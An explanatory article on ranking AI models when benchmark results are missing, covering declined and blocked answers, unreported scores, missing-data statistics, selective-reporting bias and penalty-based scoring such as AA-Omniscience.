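# Comparing AI systems on leaderboards when answers or results are missing

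## Where the gaps in a leaderboard come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI systems, called items, and a rule for scoring the replies. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A leaderboard ranks models by score. If it covers several benchmarks, its organisers usually combine the scores into one composite score per model, most simply by averaging them. In June 2026, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis combined ten tests, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

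A leaderboard ranks models using a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark (or, for a single benchmark, one column per item). Averaging a row is straightforward when every cell holds a score, but when some cells are empty, the ranking depends on how the organisers handle them.

Suppose model A scores 90 in maths and 60 in coding, while model B scores 90 in maths and has no coding score. Averaging the available scores gives A 75 and B 90, so B leads by 15 points only because its coding score is missing, and it may never have taken that test. With complete results, B would beat A only if it scored above 60 in coding, and the table doesn't show whether it would. Counting the missing score as zero doesn't help much, because it lowers B's average to 45, 30 points behind A, without any evidence of how well B codes.

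Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, formally stated the problem of ranking a set of language-processing systems when only some of them have a score on any given task. The usual approaches at the time were to discard data or ignore some of the tasks, and Himmi and colleagues objected that both can bias the result. Their problem concerns systems that lack a score on an entire task, but a model can also lack results for single items within a test it took. It is useful to distinguish these two kinds of gap because different people cause them.

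### Gaps inside a test

Sometimes a model replies that it does not know or will not answer, which is called a declined answer, or abstention. The share of items that a model attempts is its answer rate. Sometimes a safety filter stops an item before or while the model works on it, which is called a blocked request. If a second model then answers instead, the result is a fallback answer. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback answers on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index when it tested Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* confirms that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch for fear of misuse.

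Other item gaps are technical failures. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies and kept everything else constant. Some hosts returned rate-limit errors (too many requests in too short a time), others sent back empty or cut-off replies, and a few replies ran into the ten-minute time limit. For this experiment, Epoch AI retried each item up to three times and then counted an error as a wrong answer, so some hosts' scores dropped substantially for reasons unrelated to the model. On its public benchmarking hub, which also includes scores from outside sources, Epoch AI normally clears all errors from its own runs before reporting a score.

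Testers also skip items. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 coding problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified on its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 334 problems would score 70.0% if graded on the 477 it attempted, but 66.8% if graded on all 500.

### Whole tests that are missing

Coverage is the share of a leaderboard's benchmarks for which a model has a score. Some gaps in coverage are nobody's fault. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a matrix of 14 benchmarks and 39 models dating from February 2019 to December 2025. Of its 546 cells, 246 hold a score (45%, although the paper reports 42%). Models from before 2023 lack scores on tests such as GPQA and SWE-bench because those tests did not exist yet. Models from after 2024 often lack scores on HellaSwag or WinoGrande, older tests that developers no longer routinely report. Only 19 of the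 39 models have scores on all five of the paper's core benchmarks.

In other cases, evaluators choose not to run a test or can't run it. Himmi and colleagues give as reasons the cost of large benchmarks, limited computing power, private systems and data that has to stay in-house. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions under that rule. Epoch AI dropped some hosts altogether because they capped replies at a length too short for a model to finish the test.

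Another kind of gap is the unreported result, a benchmark score that the developer has not published, whether or not anyone ran the test. The definition covers both cases because outsiders usually can't tell them apart. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes this difficulty with Param2 and Krutrim-2, two Indian models without a published score on GPQA Diamond. The public record doesn't show whether the developers ran the test and withheld the result or never ran it.

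Unreported results are very common. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Even the most frequent, the maths competition AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most frequent appeared in 16.0%. The study covered press releases and company blogs but not model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release, so some of the missing scores probably exist elsewhere. Still, Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that the announcements reflect everything a company tests internally, and they describe the published benchmarks as a curated subset.

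Whether the party behind a gap gains by it depends partly on how the leaderboard treats the empty cell:

| Gap | Who causes it | Does that party gain in the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Declined answer | The model, as its developer trained it | Only if wrong answers cost points or declined items drop out of the score |
| Blocked request | The developer, through its safety filter | Not if it counts as wrong; possibly if the item drops out or a fallback answer counts |
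| Timeout, API error, cut-off reply | The hosting company or the tester's own set-up | Usually not; the model loses points if errors count as wrong |
| Skipped item | The tester | Only if the tester is also the developer and the skipped items are harder than the rest |
| Test too new or out of use | Nobody in particular | Nobody plans it, but a model gains if the absent test is a hard one |
| Test too costly, or terms unacceptable | The tester or the owner of the test | No, though the model may gain or lose |
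| Unreported result | The developer | Yes, if empty cells drop out and the score would have pulled the average down |

Unreported results are the clearest cause for suspicion, because the developer can look at a score before deciding whether to publish it. Choosing which results to publish by how good they look is called selective reporting. Declined answers raise a milder form of the same problem, because a model whose confidence estimates are even roughly accurate will decline mostly questions it would have gotten wrong. A server crash, by contrast, removes answers regardless of whether they are right.

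### How empty the table is

The best recent count comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, who built a large matrix of scores to test a method for predicting missing ones. They started with a few widely discussed models and collected every score in the developers' release posts, technical reports and similar documents. Those documents usually quote competitors' scores too, so they added each competitor to the list and repeated the search until they found no new ones. They then added scores from independent leaderboards.

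In May 2026 the resulting table had 188 rows and 316 columns, and 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) held a score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Requiring each benchmark to have scores for at least 16 models, rather than eight, shrinks the table to 53 models and 53 benchmarks, and more than half of its cells are still blank.

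| Score matrix | Models | Benchmarks | Cells with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores, May 2026, before filtering | 188 | 316 | 7.6% |
| The same, after filtering | 84 | 133 | 23.3% |
| Public scores, August 2026, before filtering | 283 | 712 | 4.3% |
| The same, after filtering | 129 | 253 | 15.0% |
| HELM, after filtering | 83 | 207 | 57% |
| Every Eval Ever, after filtering | 653 | 498 | 7.7% |

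The table is getting emptier as it grows. Between May and August, the number of scores nearly doubled but the number of cells more than tripled, because each new benchmark adds a column that starts blank for almost all existing models. HELM is much fuller than the rest, probably because its organisers run the tests themselves. Every Eval Ever, a community repository that gathers results from many sources, looks more like the public record.

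A high fill rate can also make a matrix look better than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that scores in the same column may come from different prompts, reasoning budgets or versions of the test, and that a change in the testing software alone can shift a score by more than five points. A stricter collector would leave some of those cells empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also note that the filled cells tend to pair popular models with popular benchmarks, so the gaps are far from random.

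### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians describe the pattern of gaps in a table with three terms that go back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. In what follows, O stands for everything on record (the scores in the table, plus facts such as a model's size and release date), U for the unknown values that belong in the empty cells, and M for the pattern of gaps.

- Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if P(M | O, U) = P(M), so that the chance of a gap is unrelated to any value, known or unknown. A server fails at random during a test run and wipes out whichever items happen to be in progress.
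- They are missing at random (MAR) if P(M | O, U) = P(M | O). The chance of a gap may vary, but only with things on record. An organiser runs a costly test only on models known to be large, say. Once one takes size into account, the absence of a score carries no further hint of how the model would have done.
- They are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of a gap still depends on U after one has taken all of O into account. A developer runs a test, gets a poor score and leaves it out of the release post. Here the empty cell is itself evidence of a low score.

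The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because such gaps can be entirely systematic. The gaps in the 39-model matrix closely follow release dates, and they would still be MAR if release date fully explained them.

Real gaps can be hard to classify, especially those from blocked requests. Epoch AI found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving newer models, so server errors depend on release date and aren't MCAR, although they look random. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulated all three kinds of missingness in tables of models by items. For MCAR they deleted entries at a uniform rate, and for MNAR they deleted every wrong answer to some of the items. They give safety refusals as a real-world example of both MCAR and MNAR. A filter that blocks requests by topic doesn't fit either label very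 well. Its gaps cluster in subjects like biology, so they aren't completely random. But if, within a subject, blocking is unrelated to whether the model would have answered correctly, then the subject explains the gaps and MAR is the better label. The gaps would be MNAR if the filter mainly caught questions that the model would have got wrong.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ran a common set of tests on open models. Of the 4,576 models, 181 had incomplete results. Kearns found no link between the gaps and model size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models. That seems reasonable, especially because the developers did not choose which results to show. But the check covers only recorded information. No analysis of the table alone can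 distinguish MAR from MNAR, because that would require the missing values. When a release post has a suspicious gap, the only real remedy is for someone else to run the test.

### What the ranking is supposed to measure

Knowing every cause of the gaps would not settle how to score them. The testers of Claude Fable 5 knew why some of their items were blocked, but they still disagreed about what to do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some tried to measure the model on its own, without the weaker model that supplied the fallback answers, while others scored the whole service, including refusals and fallback answers.

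A leaderboard can measure what a model can do or what a user receives, and both are sensible things to want to know. If it measures ability, a blocked or timed-out item is a failed measurement that should be repeated, estimated or left out. If it measures what a user receives, nothing is missing, because the customer asked a question and got no answer, or got one from another model, and the score should include that. Whoever builds the ranking has to choose between these purposes before deciding how to treat failures inside a test. The choice matters mostly for individual items. When a developer withholds a whole benchmark score, customers still receive the same model, so the missing number would be useful for either purpose.

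## How selective gaps bias an average

The simplest way to handle empty cells is to average only the scores that exist. The result can differ from the average over a complete row, by an amount that depends on how many scores are missing and how much they differ from the others.

Let m be the share of a model's scores that is missing. The full mean is a weighted average of the two parts:

full mean = (1 − m) × observed mean + m × missing mean

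Subtracting this from the observed mean gives the bias:

observed mean − full mean = m × (observed mean − missing mean)

Suppose a developer publishes seven scores that average 80 and leaves out three that average 60. The full mean is (7 × 80 + 3 × 60) / 10 = 74, so the published average is 6 points too high. This error equals the fraction of scores left out times the difference between the two averages, 0.3 × (80 − 60) = 6.

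Statisticians often write this another way. Let Y be a score, and let R be 1 if the score is observed and 0 if it is missing. Then

bias = Cov(R, Y) / P(R = 1)

The covariance, Cov(R, Y), is positive when high scores are more likely to appear than low ones. It equals E[RY] − E[R] × E[Y], which here is 0.7 × 80 − 0.7 × 74 = 4.2. Dividing by the observed share of 0.7 gives 6 again. If high and low scores are equally likely to appear, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however many cells are empty.

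This version also shows why selective gaps can bias averages more in sparse tables. If c is the coverage, the bias equals the correlation between R and Y, times the standard deviation of the scores, times √((1 − c)/c). *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compiles 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, which fill 10.3% of the table. At that coverage, the square root is about 3. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of only 0.1 between a score's value and whether it is published raises the model's average by about 6 points.

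The formula applies whatever the reason for the gap, and the bias can be negative. For example, a recent model might average 75 on nine tests and have no result on a tenth, an old, easy test that nobody runs any more. If it would score 95 on that test, its mean over all ten would be 77, so the observed mean is 2 points too low.

### Equal coverage, unequal bias

Leaderboard organisers sometimes require a minimum coverage before they rank a model. That limits m, but it puts no limit on the other half of the formula. Here are two invented models, each with seven of ten scores published:

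| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of seven published scores | 80 | 78 |
| Mean of three unpublished scores | 60 | 78 |
| Full mean | 74 | 78 |
| Bias of the published average | +6 | 0 |

Model A leads by 2 points on the published averages but trails by 4 on the full averages. A coverage rule would treat the two models identically.

Bias can change a ranking only if it differs between models. If both models were missing results for the same three tests and did equally badly on them relative to their other scores, both averages would be 6 points too high and the order would still be right. Selective reporting distorts rankings mainly because developers leave out different tests, and some leave out worse results than others.

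### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

The bias formula does not include the number of items, runs or benchmarks. If the developer of model A ran each of the seven published tests a hundred times, it would get a very precise estimate of 80, but the bias would still be 6. The bias would also be 6 if the developer took a hundred tests instead of ten and again left out the worst 30%, with the same 20-point difference.

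More data can make matters worse by making a biased average look more certain. Suppose the published average of 80 has a standard error of 4 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72 to 88, which includes the true average of 74. With four times as many items, the standard error falls to 2 points and the interval runs from about 76 to 84, which excludes 74.

The top model on a leaderboard is probably there partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied this bias, known as the winner's curse, and its correction for the first-placed model ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. More data reduces this bias because it comes from random noise. It shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items roughly halve it. Selective gaps behave more like the flaw that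 *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark judged by language models. The judges preferred longer answers regardless of quality, and collecting more of their verdicts in the same way would not remove that preference.

### What happens when researchers delete scores on purpose

Researchers can measure how much missing results distort estimates by starting with a full table, deleting cells by a known rule and checking how well they recover the true values. Qu and colleagues did this with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. They generated abilities and item properties, used them to simulate tables of results (1,000 models by 1,000 items by default), and repeated each setting 50 times. They compared five fitting methods, including their own, cBMM.

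When answers were missing completely at random (MCAR), estimation error rose as the share of deleted answers went from 0% to 80%. Four of the methods were about equally accurate, and the fifth, the software package py-irt, was less accurate throughout.

For MAR, they made deletion more likely for higher row and column numbers, and adjusted the rule to reach the same overall deletion rates. The results followed the same pattern as under MCAR. This is expected because they had drawn abilities and difficulties without regard to position. The model in row 900 has more gaps than the one in row 100, but it is no more likely to be weak.

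In the missing-not-at-random (MNAR) case, where only wrong answers to randomly chosen items were deleted, mirt, a standard item response theory (IRT) package, consistently failed to produce estimates, even when deletion was mild. cBMM still ranked the models largely correctly and estimated the underlying scores accurately.

That last result offers limited reassurance about leaderboards, because the deletion rule treated every model alike. The same rule can be applied to a simple average, with a fifth of the 1,000 items picked. A model that would get 60% right keeps its 600 right answers and loses 80 of its 400 wrong ones, so it scores 600/920, or 65.2%. A model that would get 40% right scores 400/880, or 45.5%. Both scores are more than 5 points too high, but the models are in the correct order and the difference between them has hardly changed. If the rule applied only to the first model,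 its 65.2% would put it ahead of a rival that scored 63% with no results missing. A developer that chooses which of its own results to publish creates this kind of one-sided gap.

Lin and Lin ran a test closer to the leaderboard problem, deleting whole benchmark scores. They took a nearly complete table of 30 older model configurations and 143 BIG-bench tasks and kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells. They chose which cells to keep at random in some runs, and favoured high scores or low scores in others. When they favoured high scores, a score one standard deviation above the task's average had about 7.4 times the weight of an average score in the draw. The preference for low scores was equally strong. They then estimated one overall ability per model and checked how well the resulting order matched the order on held-out tasks.

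| Cells kept | Scores favoured | Rank correlation with held-out tasks | Average shift from the ranking without deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None (random) | 0.174 | 3.7 places |
| 25% | High | 0.112 | 5.0 places |
| 25% | Low | 0.074 | 6.6 places |
| 75% | None (random) | 0.206 | 1.3 places |
| 75% | High | 0.148 | 3.4 places |
| 75% | Low | 0.188 | 2.9 places |

The correlations are all low, because a single overall ranking predicts such varied tasks poorly even from a full table. Each row also averages only three rounds of deletion, so small differences mean little. Still, the table that kept 75% of its cells, favoring high scores, predicted the held-out tasks worse than the table that kept a random 25%, despite having three times as much data.

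Evidence from outside AI evaluation also supports this. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods of imputation (putting an estimated value in an empty cell) on 12 general datasets, on subjects such as house prices and wine quality. Their own method, MatrixFormer, had an error of 0.69 standard deviations of the column under MCAR, 0.83 under MAR and 1.54 under MNAR. Eight of the nine methods did worst under MNAR. The amount of missing data mattered much less. Averaged over the three mechanisms, MatrixFormer's error was 1.17 with 10% of the values missing and 0.97 with 50% missing.

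### Why the table can't show whether its gaps are selective

In these experiments, the researchers still had the values they had deleted. Someone reading a real leaderboard knows the missing share and the observed mean, but the formula also requires the mean of the missing values, which they can't work out from the table.

In the earlier example, the seven published scores average 80. If the three missing scores also average 80, the bias is 0. If they average 60, it is 6, and if they average 95, it is −4.5. The published table is the same in all three cases, so readers cannot calculate the bias from it. They can only calculate that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the full mean must lie between 56 and 86.

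Predicting the missing scores from a model's size, release date and results on related tests doesn't solve the problem, because an analyst can't tell from the table whether missing scores follow the same relationships as observed ones. For any account in which scores are missing not at random (MNAR), there is a missing at random (MAR) account that fits the observed cells equally well, in which the missing scores do follow those relationships. The table can show that gaps are not completely random, for instance if they track release dates, but not that release dates fully explain them.

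Some statistical methods are meant to detect MNAR from observed data alone. They assume a shape for the complete data, such as a bell curve, and treat a thin lower tail as a sign that low values are missing. Benchmark scores have no known shape, so the conclusion would depend on the assumed one. After all their tests, Lin and Lin say the process behind the gaps in their table "remains unidentified".

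### Evidence from outside the table

If an independent tester runs the three missing tests and gets an average of 60, the bias is known. In practice, the comparison needs care because test conditions differ. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers on certain benchmarks, but a lower score alone doesn't prove selection. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes experiments in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold (the software that controls the model and gives it tools) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points.

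An auditor can allow for differences between its set-up and the developer's by also running the published tests. Suppose the auditor gets an average of 78 on the seven published tests, where the developer reported 80, and 58 on the three omitted ones. The auditor's set-up seems to lower scores by about 2 points, so the omitted tests would average about 60 under the developer's set-up. The auditor should also check how similar models do on the three omitted tests, because if they score low too, the model's low score is weak evidence that the developer was hiding something.

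Most of the available audits check whether published scores are accurate, which is easier than checking how missing scores bias an average. Epoch AI collected GPQA Diamond scores from developers' papers, blog posts and documentation, compared them with its own standardised runs, and concluded that they matched. It has also recorded a large discrepancy for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic published 65%, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs, and attributed the gap to differences in settings. The general agreement suggests that published scores are generally accurate, but it isn't evidence about the missing ones, because a developer can report seven scores accurately and still leave out the three worst.

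*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer to testing for selection. The researchers took 19 benchmarks created in 2024 or later. At least one of eight major developers had publicly reported results on nine of them, and none had reported results on the other ten. The researchers estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the paper's central rate of 0.55 units a year. The researchers then repeated the comparison with random splits of the benchmarks to see whether the difference could be due to chance. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so the difference was not statistically significant.

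This is weak evidence against large-scale cherry-picking. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also counts a benchmark as reported if any of the eight developers ever reported it, so it would not detect a company that publishes its GPQA score for one model and omits it for the next. Even if the difference had been significant, training aimed at the popular benchmarks could have caused it just as easily as selective reporting.

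Lin and Lin added outside scores, measured by Artificial Analysis, on 13 of their benchmarks. When they added only scores for tests that a model's developer had already reported, with all benchmarks weighted equally, models moved by an average of 5.6 places out of 354. When they added all the available scores, models moved by an average of 11.3 places. Most of the extra scores filled gaps where a model had no earlier result on that benchmark. Selective reporting is one possible reason for the movement, but different test settings and the amount of new evidence would also change the rankings.

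Third-party evaluations are scarce, at least for models whose weights anyone can download. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on such models and found that only eight included one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes marking every score that only the developer has reported, so that readers can see which scores lack an outside check. Unreported results would need a separate list, since they have no score to mark.

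### The same bias inside a single test

The formula works for individual questions as well as for whole benchmarks. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. It declines 20, of which it would have got 5 right. It answers 65 of the other 80 correctly, so its accuracy on attempted questions is 81.25%. The missing share is 0.2 and the model's accuracy on the declined questions would have been 25%, so the bias is 0.2 × (81.25 − 25) = 11.25 points.

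A second model with the same ability might also decline 20 questions, but at random. On average it would lose 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so its accuracy would stay at 70%. The 11-point difference between the two models comes entirely from how well the first one recognises questions it is likely to get wrong. That skill is useful, but reporting it as "accuracy" makes it look like knowledge of the subject.

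Testers can often recover missing answers themselves, which is harder with unreported benchmarks. They can ask the model the declined questions again and require an answer. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses, and the first model's 5 out of 20 is what blind guessing would produce on questions with four options. Without this second run, accuracy on attempted questions means little unless the answer rate is reported next to it, since a model could score 100% by answering only the question it was surest of.

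## Setting a penalty for wrong answers

Under plain accuracy, wrong and declined answers both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Accuracy on attempted items instead rewards a model for declining. A compromise is to keep every item in the total and subtract points for errors. A correct answer scores 1, a declined answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L, where L is the error penalty.

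### When answering pays

Suppose a model's answer to an item has probability p of being right. Declining is worth 0. Answering is worth, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

The penalty that produces a chosen confidence threshold t is L = t/(1 − t).

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t |
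|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

The threshold is the same for every item and every model. It doesn't depend on how many questions the model has already answered correctly, which makes the rule harder to game than most alternatives.

Some tests avoid negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, partial credit t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule on another scale. Adding L to the marks 1, 0 and −L and then dividing by 1 + L gives 1, t and 0, where t = L/(1 + L). With L = 1, a model that averages 20 points out of 100 under the penalty averages (20 + 100)/2 = 60 under partial credit. The same formula converts every model's average, so the ranking stays the same.

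*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the general form of this result. A machine that reads characters can name the most probable character or reject the image and leave it to a person. It should reject whenever the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections. No other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. The proof assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. If a model assigns its answers a probability of 80% but only 60% of them are right, it will answer at a threshold of 70% when it should abstain.

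### The penalty in exams

Exam boards met this problem long before AI testers did. On a question with k options, a blind guess is right once in k tries. The classical correction for guessing takes off 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer, so that a blind guess is worth nothing on average:

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0

With four options L is 1/3 and t is 25%. With five, L is 1/4 and t is 20%. In general t = 1/k.

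The College Board, which runs the American SAT and Advanced Placement exams, used this correction for decades, but dropped the penalty from the Advanced Placement exams in 2011 and from the SAT in 2016. Other exams still penalize wrong answers. For each four-option question, India's medical entrance exam, NEET, gives four marks for a right answer and takes one off for a wrong answer. L is therefore 0.25, slightly too little to cancel out blind guessing.

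One objection to the penalty is that it makes scores depend on willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. A student who can rule out one option of four has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, so a guess is worth an average of 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a point, which a cautious student loses by leaving the question blank. *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (2020), by Katherine Coffman and David Klinowski, reports that women skipped many more questions than men on Chile's university entrance exam when it had a penalty. After Chile removed the penalty, that gap shrank, and so did the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tries out exam scoring schemes on language models, lists test anxiety as another drawback of the penalty and points out that language models don't suffer from it.

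The exam penalty also doesn't reward declining. The best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, because the four probabilities add up to 100%. A model with accurate confidence estimates therefore never lowers its expected score by answering, even at L = 1/3. At that penalty, a blind guess scores zero on average, the same as declining. To reward declining on multiple-choice questions, L has to be larger than 1/(k − 1). On open questions, where a blind guess is almost never right, any penalty above zero discourages guessing.

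The results in *Check The Scoreboard* fit this. The paper ranked 31 models by plain accuracy and again under the exam penalty, and the two rankings were highly correlated. Models rarely declined to answer on the two easier question sets but declined more often on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. GPT models seldom declined, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did.

### When a penalty changes the order

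Suppose model A answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and declines 30. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses L points, their scores are 60 − 40L and 55 − 15L.

| Error penalty L | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 | A |
| 0.2 | 52 | 52 | Tie |
| 1/3 | 46.7 | 50 | B |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | B |
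| 3 | −60 | 10 | B |

They tie at L = 0.2, and B leads at any higher penalty. The crossover is the difference in correct answers divided by the difference in wrong ones:

L* = (correct A − correct B) / (wrong A − wrong B) = 5/25 = 0.2

The formula applies when one model has both more right answers and more wrong answers than the other. If A had more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it would lead at every penalty.

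The corresponding threshold is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. A attempted 30 more questions than B and got 5 more right, a yield of 5/30, or about 17%. A's extra answers help its rank only if that yield is above the threshold.

Small crossovers are also sensitive to changes in a few answers. If A had got 58 right and 42 wrong, the systems would tie at a penalty of 3/27, or 0.11. Changing two answers out of 100 nearly halves the crossover, so a crossover from a short test needs an error margin like any other result.

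### How to game the other scores

We can apply the same test to any other score by asking how likely a system must be to get a declined item right before answering it would raise the score.

Under plain accuracy, guessing raises a system's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Ravikumar (2026) makes this point in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* about MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question, where a uniform guess earns 0.25 on average and declining earns nothing.

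When a leaderboard scores accuracy only on attempted questions, an extra answer helps only if its chance of being right is above the model's current accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy can raise its score by skipping every question on which it is less than 80% sure. Its higher accuracy then raises the threshold for answering, so it gains by skipping more questions until only one answer is left.

F-scores try to balance the two. The usual version is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all items and accuracy over attempted items, which simplifies to

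F = 2 × correct / (all items + attempted items)

An extra answer with probability p of being correct adds an average of 2p to the numerator of the F-score and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score, F, if p > F/2. Model B has an F-score of 110/170, or 64.7%, so it should answer any question it has a better than 32% chance of getting right. A weak model with an F-score of 20% should answer whenever its chance is better than 10%. The F-score therefore rewards guessing most in the weakest models. The threshold also can't exceed 50%, so the F-score can't represent uses in which errors are very harmful.

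A hallucination rate usually means the share of wrong answers among some group of items. If the group is all the items the model did not answer correctly, answering more questions can never lower the rate, because a wrong answer adds an error and a correct one shrinks the group without removing any errors. Model B has 15 errors among 45 such items, a rate of 33%. If it correctly answered 10 of the questions it declined, its rate would rise to 43% (15 of 35).

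| Score | Model A | Model B | Answering helps if the chance of being right is above | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% | 0% | Always guess |
| Accuracy on attempted items | 60% | 78.6% | Current accuracy on attempted items | Answer only the easiest item |
| F-score | 60% | 64.7% | Half the current F-score | Guess freely while the score is low |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 100% | 33.3% | It never helps | Decline everything |
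| Fixed penalty, L = 1 | 20 | 40 | 50% | A weak model can decline everything and score 0 |

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis uses a fixed penalty in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version, which had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models had no access to tools, and the prompt told them to answer only if confident. Another model then graded each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The main score is

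index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

This is the fixed-penalty rule with L = 1, on a scale from −100 to 100. A partially correct answer earns 0, the same as a declined one. In 2024, Jason Wei and colleagues suggested a penalty but left its size open. Jackson and colleagues built on this by setting the penalty equal to the reward for a right answer, so a model scores above zero only if it is right more often than wrong.

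They also report a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. In the first results, xAI's Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64%, so it gave wrong answers to 64% of the remaining 61%, or 39% of all questions. GPT-5 had the same accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on only 36% but wrong on about 31%, and it took first place with an index of 4.8. It would have beaten GPT-5 at any penalty above roughly 0.2 per wrong answer.

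#### Declining nearly everything

Only three of the 36 models in those first results scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth with a score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and add that models rarely behave this way, since the lowest answer rate was 42% and the next lowest 65%.

Six months later MiniCPM5-1B, a very small open model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, came close to it. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it declined the vast majority of questions and scored −1, while other models of about its size guessed and scored between −70 and −89. For a time it had the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. Combined with its score, this rate implies that it got no more than about 1% of the questions right. In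 a Hugging Face discussion, someone took a result like this for state-of-the-art truthfulness. A reply explained that many of the questions are too hard for models of this size, which can look truthful by refusing often.

Declining to answer is better than making things up, and Artificial Analysis is right to give credit for it. But this makes the score a poor measure of small models' knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right. It scored −12, 11 points below the smaller model, which got almost nothing right. The larger model would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were under about 0.4.

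#### Current scores

Version 1.1 of the test has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis took out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the first version and the two sets of scores are not comparable. The index is now called the net score, but the arithmetic is the same. These were the leaders on 1 November 2026 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, before the releases of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon later that month:

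| Place | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort): 68% | Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort): 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (extra-high effort): 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort): 46 | Claude Opus 5.5 (extra-high effort): 66% | Command A+: 14% |

The Claude runs allowed fallback answers.

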